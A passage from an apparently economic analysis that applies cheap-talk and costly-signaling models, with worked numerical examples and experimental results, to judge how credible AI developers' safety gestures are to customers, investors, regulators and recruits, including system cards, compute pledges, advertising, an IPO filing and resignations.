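In the running example, cheap talk is uninformative because a careless developer always wants people to think it is careful. But a developer may not want people to overrate its system by too much. Suppose a system's safety is a type *t* between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and a hospital chooses how much to trust the system, on the same scale. The hospital wants its trust to match the type. The developer wants the hospital's trust to be one point above the type, because a hospital that trusts the system more buys more. It doesn't want trust to be five points above the type, because the hospital would then use the system for work it can't do safely, and the developer would share the blame for the accidents.

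Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, introduced the standard model of this situation. The *bias*, *b*, is how much more trust the developer wants than its type deserves. If the hospital's trust is *a*, the payoffs are

developer: −(*a* − *t* − *b*)²

hospital: −(*a* − *t*)².

Both payoffs are zero at best and fall faster the further the hospital's trust is from what each side wants.

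With a bias of 1, the developer can't credibly state its exact type. If the hospital believed every number, a developer of type 4 would say 5. The hospital would learn to subtract a point, the developer would add another, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose developers say only whether their type is below or above 3. The hospital then chooses the average of the group, which is 1.5 for "below 3" and 6.5 for "above 3". A developer of type 3 would like a trust of 4, which is 2.5 points from either, so it has no preference between them. Developers below 3 prefer 1.5 and those above 3 prefer 6.5, so none of them has a reason to lie.

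The upper group has to be much wider than the lower one. Otherwise, developers near the top of the lower group would be tempted to exaggerate slightly and claim to be in the upper one. In this example, each group must be 4*b* wider than the one below. With a bias of 1, three groups would need more than 12 points of a 10-point scale, so talk can separate developers into at most two groups. With a bias of 2, the dividing line falls to 1, and with a bias of 2.5 or more, talk conveys nothing.

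So even when talk is informative, it is least precise about the safest systems. Developers of types 4 and 10, for example, make the same announcement.

### Adding money

In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) let the sender, here the AI developer, burn money as well as talk. Every outcome possible with talk alone remains possible, because outsiders may ignore the burned money. But burning money also allows an outcome in which every developer reveals its exact type.

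A developer with a bias of *b* gains 2*b* per point from a small increase in trust, so the required spending has to rise by 2*b* per point to remove the temptation to pass for a slightly higher type. Type 0 burns nothing, so type *t* burns 2*bt*, or 2*t* with a bias of 1. A developer of type 4 burns 8 and loses another 1 because the hospital trusts it one point less than the developer would like, for a total loss of 9. If it burned 10 to pass for a 5, it would get exactly the trust it wanted but lose 10. If it burned 6 to pass for a 3, it would lose another 4 from being trusted too little, which also makes 10.

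The average developer has a type of 5 and burns 10, so full revelation leaves developers with an average payoff of −11. The table compares this with other possible outcomes.

| Outcome with a bias of 1 | Average amount burned | Developer's average payoff | Hospital's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers convey nothing | 0 | −9.3 | −8.3 |
| Developers say "below 3" or "above 3" | 0 | −4.1 | −3.1 |
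| Developers say "below 2" or "2 to 8", and those above 8 burn 15 to 19 | 3.4 | −6.3 | −1.9 |
| Every developer reveals its type by burning 2*t* | 10 | −11 | 0 |

On average, developers do best with the two vague statements, and they would rather convey nothing than reveal everything by burning money. Every type, not just the unsafe ones that would like to stay hidden, does better with the vague statements than with full revelation. This includes type 10, which loses 20.25 when the hospital groups it with the 4s and 21 when it burns money to be fully recognized.

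The third row combines talk and money. Austen-Smith and Banks claimed that a sender could always add spending at the top of a talk-only outcome in this way without reducing the number of different messages. *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2006) identifies an error in their proof. The claim still holds under a standard regularity condition, which this example and most applications satisfy. Without that condition, Kartik proved only that a sender can add the spending if they give up one of the messages.

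Kartik's other main result is more relevant to safety announcements. Apart from some borderline cases, if talk can't matter on its own, it can't matter when senders can also burn money. Talk matters here if outsiders treat two developers that burned the same amount differently because of what they said. With a bias of 4, a hospital would learn nothing from talk alone. It could still learn each developer's type from its spending, if type *t* burned 8*t*, but the announcement would add nothing. Kartik also showed that an earlier counterexample by Austen-Smith and Banks fails, because some of the senders in it would gain by behaving differently.

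Kartik also proved that if senders can burn only very little, the outcome must be close to one with talk alone. In the example, if developers could burn at most a fifth of a point, no developer above type 1 could reveal its exact type, because the developer one point below would gain at least a quarter of a point by copying it.

### How much a sender would choose to reveal

Since many outcomes are possible, Karamychev and Visser (2016), in *Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning*, worked out which one is best for the sender on average, before it knows its type. They found that full revelation is never best, even for senders with preferences quite different from those in the example, because a sender that is vague about some neighboring types always saves more than it loses.

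In the example with types from 0 to 10, burning money helps developers only if the bias is below about 0.45. With a bias of 1, the best outcome for developers therefore has two vague statements and no burned money.

Karamychev and Visser work through a case with a smaller bias, corresponding to 0.42, and even there the safest developers burn nothing in the best outcome. Talk alone would divide developers into three groups. The best outcome has four, and only the second-lowest group, types 0.66 to 1.76, burns money. Each developer in that group burns about 0.55 points, which allows finer distinctions near the bottom of the scale but raises developers' average payoff by only about 0.01 points. An outsider who saw a developer burn money in this market should conclude that its system was fairly unsafe.

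However, developers can't choose an outcome by themselves, because it also depends on how outsiders interpret what they see. Outsiders may lose more by trusting a system too much than by trusting it too little. Karamychev and Visser consider a receiver who suffers an additional loss when things turn out worse than she had prepared for, as when a flood overtops a dyke. For the hospital, this loss could be a patient's death after it trusted a system too much.

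If that additional loss is large enough (over 100 points in this example), the hospital assumes that any vague statement came from the worst type that might have made it. Talk alone then conveys nothing, because a developer at the top of any group would be treated like the one at the bottom and would rather claim to belong to the next group up. The hospital doesn't trust any system, and developers get an average payoff of −44.3. Full revelation by burning money, which gives them −11, becomes the best outcome for developers too. The case for costly safety signals is therefore strongest when outsiders are so afraid of misplaced trust that they give vague assurances no credit.

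### An experiment with talk and money

In theory, senders can convey information through talk, burned money or both, so which they use is partly an empirical question. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, tested this on 220 students in Amsterdam. Most of them played the game described above with a bias of 1, 2 or 4, which both sides knew. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a randomly drawn type, stated a number from 0 to 10 and could burn up to 100 points. The receiver saw the number and the amount burned, then chose an action. Afterward both learned the true type. They could also look up the last ten rounds for everyone in their group of ten, so receivers had plenty of opportunity to find out how much senders exaggerated.

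By the last 20 rounds, most senders relied on talk. The table shows how many burned any money, and how much the types above 7.5 would have needed to burn for full revelation.

| Bias | Types below 2.5 that burned anything | Types above 7.5 that burned anything | Types above 7.5 that burned more than 10 | Full-revelation amount for types above 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 31% | 0% | 15 to 20 |
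| 2 | 19% | 38% | 9% | 30 to 40 |
| 4 | 14% | 42% | 14% | 60 to 80 |

The senders who burned money mostly had high types, and they burned more when the bias was larger. But they burned far less than full revelation requires, and most high types burned nothing. With a bias of 1, nearly all of those who burned any money burned 2.5 points or less.

To check whether the students had failed to understand what burning money was good for, de Haan and colleagues had 40 of them play with a bias of 1 and no talk for the first 20 rounds. These senders soon used money to communicate. In rounds 11 to 20, they burned about 1.1 points for each point of their type, roughly half of what full revelation requires. Once they could also talk, they almost stopped burning money.

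#### Whether receivers were right to trust spenders

Low types did not need to burn money because they could exaggerate by naming a higher number, but high types had few higher numbers left to name. With a bias of 4, many senders claimed to be close to 10, and receivers discounted such claims heavily. Burning money let a sender stand out from others who made the same claim.

De Haan and colleagues examined the messages above 9 to see whether burning money made them more believable. With a bias of 1, senders who burned nothing overstated their type by about 1.56 points, and receivers discounted their messages by about 1.54. For each point that a sender burned, the overstatement shrank by 0.54 and the discount by 0.52. So receivers trusted senders more when they burned more, and the increase in trust closely matched the increase in accuracy.

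With a bias of 4, burning points was a much weaker sign that a claim was accurate. Senders who burned nothing overstated their type by about 4.8 points, and each point burned reduced this by only 0.15. Receivers reduced their discount by 0.09 per point burned, so they gave spenders somewhat less credit than they deserved. Senders who claimed to be a 10 averaged about 5 if they burned nothing and between 6 and 7 if they burned 10 points.

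Burning larger amounts was better evidence of a high type. When the bias was 4, a receiver who saw a sender burn more than 10 points could be about 69 percent confident that the sender's type was above 7.5, up from 25 percent beforehand, based on the shares of senders who burned money at each level. If the sender burned nothing, her confidence should have fallen only to 20 percent, because most high types burned nothing either.

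High types who burned money also earned slightly more than those who didn't. With a bias of 4, they averaged 7.9 points a round after subtracting what they burned, compared with 5.5 for those who burned nothing. Types between 5 and 7.5 did much worse when they burned money, averaging 24 points instead of 35. Senders chose whether to burn money, so some of these gaps may come from other differences in how they played.

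### Why talk worked better than predicted

Talk conveyed more in the experiment than theory predicted. With a bias of 1, the correlation between the sender's type and the receiver's action was 0.93, compared with a predicted 0.80 in the best talk-only outcome. With a bias of 4, the correlation was 0.30 instead of the predicted zero, but receivers' actions were on average hardly closer to the true type than if they had always chosen 5.

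The likely reason is that many people dislike lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008), a sender pays a cost that grows with the size of the lie. De Haan and colleagues used the version

cost of lying = *k* × (stated type − true type)²,

where *k* measures how much the sender minds. Low types in this model still exaggerate, but each by a different amount, so receivers can work out who they are. High types all claim to be a 10.

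For example, with a bias of 1 and a *k* of 0.25, close to what de Haan and colleagues estimated from senders' behavior, a sender of type 3 claims to be about 6.1. The receiver expects this exaggeration and correctly infers a type of 3. A sender of type 3 who told the truth would do worse, because the receiver would infer a type of 0.9. All types above about 6.2 claim to be a 10, so the receiver can't tell them apart unless they also do something else, such as burn money.

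This model, in which senders burn no money, fitted senders' behavior better than the alternatives de Haan and colleagues tested. They also tried a version in which high types burn just enough to reveal themselves, but it predicted too much spending. With the numbers above, a sender of type 10 would burn about 7.3 points. The model without burned money also predicted receivers' actions well, though with a bias of 4, assuming that receivers ignored everything worked about as well. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred model can't explain why a substantial minority of high types burned money.

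A dislike of lying can even make free statements more useful than costly ones. In *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021) had 200 people play a game in pairs. Half were cooperators, who gained from cooperating if their partner did too, and half were defectors, who always gained by not cooperating. In some sessions, players could promise to cooperate before choosing, either for free or for a fee of 3 points. By the usual theory, the fee should have helped the cooperators, because only they would find a promise worth paying for.

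Cooperators averaged 30.8 points when promises were free, 26.8 when promises cost 3 points, and 21.7 when nobody could make a promise. About half of the defectors wouldn't make a false promise even when it was free and would have benefited them. The fee deterred nearly all of the defectors from making promises, but also about half of the cooperators, so pairs of cooperators missed many chances to work together.

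### Reading an expensive safety announcement

When an AI developer announces a costly safety program, an outsider should first ask whether the announcement would have told her anything without the spending. If every developer would make the same claim regardless of how safe its systems were, Kartik's result implies that she should look only at the spending and can ignore differences in wording between equally expensive announcements.

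If talk does convey something, the spending is most useful for distinguishing between developers that make the strongest possible claim. AI developers that all call themselves safe resemble the students with a bias of 4 who claimed to be close to 10. But for those students, a small expense barely changed how believable a claim was, and spending nothing was only weak evidence against them, so an outsider would be wrong to treat a developer as careless just because it didn't burn money.

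She also needs to compare the spending with how much the developer wants to be overrated, since a burned point meant less when the bias was larger. A developer about to sell shares or bid for a large contract probably has a larger bias than usual, so the same spending should persuade her less.

### Students and companies

Companies may behave differently from the students, who played for small stakes. In the experiment, 100 points were worth €1.20, so even the 20 points that the highest type had to burn for full revelation with a bias of 1 were worth only 24 cents. A company that could lose a major customer might burn much more, relative to what theory predicts, than a student who could lose a few cents.

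Experience also seems to matter. *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (2000) compared students with professional lobbyists in similar signaling games. The lobbyists behaved more as theory predicts, separated the types more clearly and earned more money. If AI developers' communications staff resemble lobbyists more than students, theory may describe them better than the Amsterdam experiment does.

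It is harder to say whether companies mind lying as much as students do. A student who types a false number knows it is false, but lawyers and publicists may write a company's announcement without knowing what the company's tests found. If lying had no drawback for the speaker, talk would convey no more than in Crawford and Sobel's model. The lying cost in Kartik's model can come from conscience, but it can also be the expected penalty if an audit exposes the lie, or the work of falsifying records. For an AI developer, the threat of lawsuits over false safety claims could be such a cost.

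The laboratory receivers also had much better information than outsiders have about AI safety. They knew the sender's bias and learned the true type after every round. By the last 20 rounds, they had seen at least 25 of their own cases and many of other people's, which probably explains why they discounted claims so accurately when the bias was 1. A hospital has no such record, because safety is largely a credence good, for estimating how much a developer exaggerates or how much less the developer exaggerates when it spends money.

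## Whether AI developers' safety gestures meet the conditions

A hospital with no record of past cases can't tell how much a developer exaggerates, but it can look at what the developer has done to support its claims. It can ask four questions, drawn from the economic models, about any such gesture.

1. Does it cost the developer anything?
2. Can outsiders see roughly how much?
3. How much of the cost would the developer get back anyway, through better products, easier recruiting or extra sales?
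4. Does a careful developer gain more from being believed than a careless one does?

The most important condition is that safe developers gain more than unsafe ones from being believed safe, because no amount of spending can separate them if they gain equally. The gesture mainly determines the cost, visibility and waste, but the gains depend on whether the developer wants to convince customers, investors, regulators or recruits.

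### Announcements

An announcement is cheap to write, so it can convince people only if the developer stands to lose something else by making it. In 2023 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued that governments and AI companies can show their intentions through costly signals, meaning statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it doesn't follow through. This definition fits a bond better than burned money, but CSET's four kinds of cost include both.

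| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example | Closest term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test AI models | Bond |
| Sunk costs | From the start | Large testing facilities | Burned money, or investment if the facilities are useful |
| Installment costs | Later | Continuing verification of AI systems | Spending that the sender could still stop |
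| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of recovering some | AI models whose workings people can understand | Investment |

CSET's report compares two decisions by AI companies. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it published a *system card*, a long document describing the dangerous behavior testers had found and what OpenAI had done about it. This took time and money, and OpenAI risked embarrassment by admitting the problems. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but released it only in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had started a rush of competing products. The report treats the system card as a signal of concern for safety and the delay as a signal of restraint, and finds that ChatGPT's huge success four months earlier had overshadowed the system card.

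The cost to Anthropic of delaying Claude's release is hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A few more months of sales at that rate would have added very little. But if Claude had come out first and won the audience that ChatGPT won, the delay may have cost Anthropic billions. As with the Mythos Preview restriction, outsiders learned of the delay late, and a shortage of computers could also explain it.

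A system card is easier to see and harder to explain away. Rosenstock suggests asking how hard it would be to send a signal without doing what it stands for, and calls this property fakeability. A system card does fairly well by this standard where outsiders can repeat the tests on the released model. But a careless developer can still leave out the tests it expects to fail, and readers may never notice.

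System cards have also become less informative because most leading developers now publish something similar. An outsider learns little when a particular developer publishes one, though she might learn something if a developer stopped. Rosenstock considers how well-meaning companies could use their lead to start norms that their competitors follow. A developer that wanted safer competitors would count that as a success, even though publishing a card would no longer set it apart. Rosenstock also warns that a signal can lose its meaning once companies know what they gain by sending it. If a government department gave contracts only to developers with long system cards, developers would write longer cards whether or not they were safer.

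Promises about future conduct are even easier to fake. Nobody can check whether a developer will keep a promise to pause until the conditions for pausing arise, and the developer can withdraw the promise before then. Anthropic did so in February 2026 without any obvious loss of business.

### Staff and computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. The promise looked very expensive because computing power is scarce in AI companies, and a chip that runs safety experiments can't train the next product at the same time.

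The wording could mean very different amounts. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year and the team received 20 percent of the 2023 amount each year, the team's share of the total would fall from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth. If OpenAI instead allocated that 20 percent only once and spread it evenly over the four years, the share would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

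Outsiders could not check which of these they were getting, or whether they were getting either. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune soon reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

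So for ten months OpenAI got publicity for an expensive gesture while avoiding most of the cost. This kind of promise would be easier to check if the developer pledged the computing time to university researchers, who would complain if they didn't receive it.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, it would have got some of the money back. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Safety researchers may find another technique like that, so even a careless developer would want some of them. An outsider should therefore count only the spending beyond what a careless developer would have spent on safety researchers.

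US accounting rules have no category for safety spending. They require companies to report what they spend on research and on advertising, but not how much of the research was about safety or how much of the advertising was about looking safe. The accounts Anthropic had to publish when it applied to sell shares in October 2026 therefore did not have to show the real amounts.

The figures for computing power are equally hard to interpret, because the same chips can test a model for dangerous abilities or train a more dangerous one. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

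Anthropic's donation-matching program is a smaller item that looks more like a gesture. In the third quarter of 2026, the company recorded $2.0 billion of charges for the program, about 12 percent of the quarter's revenue. Without them, its operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion. Outsiders can see the amount in a securities filing. But the charges were non-cash, so they took nothing out of the budget for training models, and the program presumably helps Anthropic recruit people who want to give money away. It may be evidence about who works there, but it is much weaker evidence about how thoroughly they test.

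### Branding

Anthropic's best-known safety advertisement appeared in July 2026, during the World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland. It opens with a burning house. A voice asks whether AI can be trusted, over what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd. Another voice asks who will hit the brakes if necessary, just before a shot of a cemetery. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions."

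Like the Diet Coke commercial, Anthropic's commercial tells viewers almost nothing about the product. Viewers can guess that the airtime was expensive without knowing the price, and an advertisement's cost is easier to see than a research budget. The company presumably recovered some of the money, since the commercial also showed its name to a very large number of people who had never used Claude.

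*New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) quotes mostly scornful reactions to the ad. One widely shared post made fun of the gravestones, and Altman wrote, "i thought this was satire." Altman heads a competitor, so he had reason to mock the ad whatever he believed about Anthropic's safety.

These people were reacting to the pictures and the words, not to the expense that matters in Nelson's argument. A handful of online posts can't show that nobody thought about the cost. A researcher could test whether the cost matters by showing the commercial to a random half of a group, telling some of those viewers what it cost, and comparing how much everyone in the group trusts the company afterward. If knowing the cost made no difference, the commercial might still sell Claude, but not in the way the money-burning models describe.

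#### What airlines don't advertise

Safety advertising may have another drawback. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that it reminds people of the danger. According to research by the historian Richard Popp, by the 1930s airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it advertised its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people.

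If an AI commercial frightens customers away, the developer loses sales on top of what it paid for airtime. That extra cost makes the commercial a better signal only if a careless developer would lose more of those customers than a careful one, and it isn't clear why it would. Some of the frightened people will also avoid competitors' products, so part of the loss falls on companies that didn't choose to run the commercial.

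Gioino cites polls showing that trust in AI is falling, including a Gallup survey which found that nearly half of American adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good. Amodei denies that talk of risks is the cause and blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised. The polls can't show whether he is right, because they measure attitudes to AI in general and many other things happened in the same year.

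The comparison with airlines is also limited because government inspectors check every airline, so passengers can do without safety advertising. If AI developers all kept quiet about safety, customers would have much less to rely on.

### Faults that customers notice and disasters that never come

The renewal rates in the running example, 90 and 30 percent, are believable for everyday faults but not for catastrophic ones. A model that would help somebody make a biological weapon can serve a law firm well for years, so the firm will renew.

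A lavish launch might therefore prove that a developer expects its customers to return, and so that its product is reliable. What this implies about catastrophes depends on whether reliable developers are more likely than others to be careful about them, and by how much. Suppose half of all developers are reliable, and 60 percent of the reliable ones and 40 percent of the others are careful about catastrophes. Proof of reliability then raises an outsider's confidence that a developer is careful about catastrophes from 50 percent to only 60. If developers instead make their products reliable by cutting back on tests for rare dangers, the percentages could be reversed, and the launch would lower that confidence to 40 percent.

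Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that Anthropic has focused on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected more ordinary harm, such as chatbot errors. She calls the result a "veneer of safety" that the company used in its marketing. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a similar complaint about the companies' warnings, pointing out that armies already use AI to kill people. On this view, even a perfectly convincing signal of concern about superhuman AI would not cover the harm that matters most today.

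Catastrophes could still separate careful from careless developers by a different route, because a developer that causes one may lose its whole business. Suppose that a reputation for care brings in $1.1 billion a year, and that the careful developer spends $100 million of this on testing while the careless one spends nothing. If *s* is the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe and *r* is the interest rate, the reputation is worth

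annual profit × *s* / (1 + *r* − *s*).

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year for the careful developer and 3 percent for the careless one. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the reputation is worth $16.5 billion to the careful developer and $13.3 billion to the careless one, so burning an amount between the two would separate them. At the 25 percent rate used earlier for bonds, it is worth about $3.81 billion to each, and slightly more to the careless one. This is because the careless developer saves money on testing every year from the start, while most of the expected damage comes so much later that the developer gives it little weight at that rate.

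Safety spending by a company that expects the race to end early would be poor evidence for the same reason, even if everybody agreed on the chances of a catastrophe. Nobody knows those chances well enough to agree on them. The calculation also leaves out the damage to everyone else, which a bankrupt developer wouldn't pay for.

Rosenstock describes how signals acquire meaning. In the simplest case, a sender and a receiver who both want to communicate will settle on a common language if at least one of them gets some feedback on whether they are communicating successfully. Outsiders get almost no feedback about catastrophes, and a careless developer does not want to be understood.

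### Customers

According to Gioino, Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety assures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. If so, safety branding at least partly pays for itself, and a careless developer would also want to attract those buyers.

Anthropic's customers do come back. Rijo puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 percent on September 30, 2026, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. This growth makes a first sale far more valuable. If renewing customers in the running example spent nine times as much in the second year, the reputation would be worth 100 + 9 × 90 = $910 million to the careful developer and 100 + 9 × 30 = $370 million to the careless one.

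But the growth reflects Claude's usefulness more than Anthropic's carefulness. If the only difference between the developers is a rare accident, so that the careful one keeps 99 of its customers and the careless one keeps 97, the figures become $991 million and $973 million. Customers would then have to know a careless developer's profits to within about 2 percent to tell whether a developer had burned enough money to be convincing.

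Big customers may not need to infer anything from the spending. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each paid it at least $10 million over the previous twelve months, which is enough to justify running their own tests of the models. People who use a free chatbot can't test much, and because they pay nothing, they can't take a high price as a sign of care.

Regulators and recruits don't pay the developer's price. They could look up what customers pay, but the developer chose that price to suit its customers. This weakens the case that price signals safety better than waste does, because that case rests on the assumption that the developer is trying to convince its customers. To convince anyone else, a developer has to rely on delays, refusals to sell, or spending.

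### Investors

Anthropic writes on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its legal form is "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". It also tells investors there that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose the majority of the board.

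A structure like this could be a real sacrifice, because founders give up some control and investors may pay less for shares in a company that might not maximize profit. But the founders together will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that they and the employees can overrule the trust. He also thinks Anthropic uses the filing to play down how much it would be willing to pay for safety, so that it sounds like a normal company.

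If he is right, Anthropic passed up an unusually good chance to send a costly signal. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so lying there is riskier than lying in a commercial. A plain statement that the company would give up a lot of revenue for safety might also have lowered the share price. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If such a statement had lowered the price by 1 percent, the same shares would have raised about $810 million less. Even then, the statement would distinguish a careful company from a careless one only if the careless company expected to lose more by making it, or to gain less from it elsewhere.

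The opposite strategy is to present safety as a reason to buy the shares. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, describes AI companies' calls for caution as a way to win over investors, who may see the biggest companies as the safest bet, and to build "a moat" against smaller competitors. If investors pay more for a reputation for safety, careful and careless sellers receive the same premium on the day of the sale. A careful company gains more only if investors find out which sellers are careful before it needs their money again. Anthropic could well need more money, since in June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, far less than it has promised to spend on computing over the coming years.

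#### The November 2026 statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, the best-known attack on Anthropic's safety branding, came out the day before the company sold its shares. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to court "investors, employees, and the public". It also says Anthropic has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that suits it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts the branding with what it calls a reckless attempt to build self-improving AI and consolidate power.

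The four questions apply to critics as well. Most professors lose nothing by signing a statement, and several signers run AI companies, so the signatures are close to cheap talk. The range of signers is more informative than their number, which had passed 1,000 by November 24. The signers include Nate Soares, who leads an institute that warns of human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who is better known for wanting AI to advance faster. People with such different interests are unlikely to make the same false charge for the same reason, though they may have had different things in mind when they signed.

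Their argument is strongest against branding as a sign of safety. A reputation that brings in investors, staff and political influence is valuable to any developer, and the statement says Anthropic kept the reputation while weakening the pledges behind it. An outsider would expect this from a careless developer, but she might also expect it from a careful one that had concluded its old pledges were unworkable. The change is therefore better evidence about the pledges than about the company.

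The record share sale doesn't show that investors rejected the charge. They had only a day to consider the statement, and many had presumably already decided to buy. Some may have agreed with all of it and still expected the shares to rise.

Anthropic answered similar charges in September by pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and to its policy on when to slow down. Its spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Outsiders can check parts of this by testing the released models. It is harder for them to check whether the safeguards are among the strongest, because they would need to know what competitors do in private.

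### Regulators

A careless developer may gain more than a careful one from looking safe to regulators, which would make safety spending a poor signal of safety. Regulators inspect a developer less when they trust it, and a careless developer has more to lose from inspections. Suppose a strict inspection law would cost a careful developer $20 million in paperwork and a careless one $500 million, because the careless one would have to run all the tests it had skipped. To avoid the law, the careless developer would spend up to 25 times as much on looking safe as the careful one would. Regulators therefore have some reason to be suspicious of lavish safety spending just before a vote on such a law.

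Asking for inspections is the opposite case, because a careless developer has more to lose than a careful one if the inspections happen. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for rules and for independent tests before companies release their most advanced models. The Associated Press reported that some experts, analysts and former government evaluators suspected the companies of wanting public favor and a role in writing the rules. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

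How much a call for regulation reveals depends on whether it might succeed. If a developer's support made the law in the example 5 percentage points more likely, that support would cost the careless developer an expected $25 million. A reputation for care is worth $130 million to the careless developer, so it would support the law too. Its support would have to raise the law's chance of passing by more than 26 percentage points for the expected cost to exceed the value of the reputation.

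In September 2026, a company that asked Washington for strict AI regulation seemed unlikely to get it. President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax, so even a careless company could ask him fairly safely. The same request to a state governor who was about to sign a bill would be better evidence that the company is safe. Anthropic's long record is also some evidence, because it has asked for regulation under different governments, with different chances of getting it.

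The content of the rules matters too. A large developer might welcome a law whose paperwork would ruin its smaller competitors, as Rolfes's mention of a moat implies, and it could benefit from such a law even if it were careless. Asking for a rule that hurts careless developers of every size, such as surprise inspections of unreleased models, would be more convincing.

Regulators can also test models directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency, already evaluates some companies' models. An agency with access to a company's models and internal test results has less reason to care how much the company spends on its image.

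### Recruits

People who take a job at an AI developer soon find out how it works, so safety is close to an experience good for them, and the repeat-business effect has a firmer basis than with customers. Suppose 100 safety researchers are each worth $1 million a year more to a developer than they are paid, and they stay for four years if it is careful and one year if it isn't. Attracting them is worth $400 million to a careful developer and $100 million to a careless one. The careful developer could burn $150 million to attract them and still gain, but a careless one that copied it would lose $50 million.

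The gap may be larger than this, because a careless developer gets little benefit from researchers whose warnings it ignores. It may also be smaller, because employees may tolerate a developer's carelessness if they would give up a lot of money by leaving. As an example of the sums involved, Rijo reports that Anthropic's stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 for about 5,300 employees, an average of roughly $415,000 each in six months.

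#### What resignations reveal

Someone who resigns in public gives up a salary to complain, which makes the complaint worth listening to. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in February 2026 researchers responsible for safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic left within about a week and warned of risks. In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, quit in a post on X that called for a pause in development. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

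An outsider should compare the number of such resignations with what she would expect from a careful company of the same size, because the headlines would be alarming whether there was one or several. If careful developers average one such resignation a year and careless ones average three, and people decide independently of each other, then an outsider who starts out 50 percent confident that a developer is careful should move to 71 percent after a year with one resignation, or to 21 percent after a year with three.

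The comparison is harder between companies. A developer that hires people because they worry about safety will lose more of them over the same decision than one whose staff have never thought about it. Fortune notes that Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes and that most of the criticism was aimed at OpenAI. Because Anthropic tries to hire people who worry about safety, its record is somewhat more reassuring than the same record would be at a developer that doesn't. But its staff also had more valuable shares to protect as the share sale approached.

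The Associated Press reported that the companies saw Coxon's departure as an opportunity to point out their safety efforts and present themselves as cautious leaders, at a time when they needed new capital. They could do this easily because his post confirmed their own message that the danger was real.

Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no competitor would act as responsibly. His account doesn't sort the two workplaces neatly into careful and careless. If he is right, a recruit could correctly infer from Anthropic's safety spending that her future colleagues share her fears, and then join a company that goes ahead despite them.

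## How much the models predict developers will spend

In the signaling models, a developer must waste a definite amount of money to convince a recruit or a customer that it is careful. In the running example, the careful developer burns $130 million, the most the careless one could gain from being thought careful, and the careless one burns nothing. Lai and Ng (2023), in *Does Competition Increase Advertising?*, find the same pattern in an extension of Milgrom and Roberts's model in which a firm may fail before its customers return.

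### What changes the amount

At a fixed price, the least-cost separating amount is

contracts × profit per contract × (1 + *s* × *k*) × (1 − *q*).

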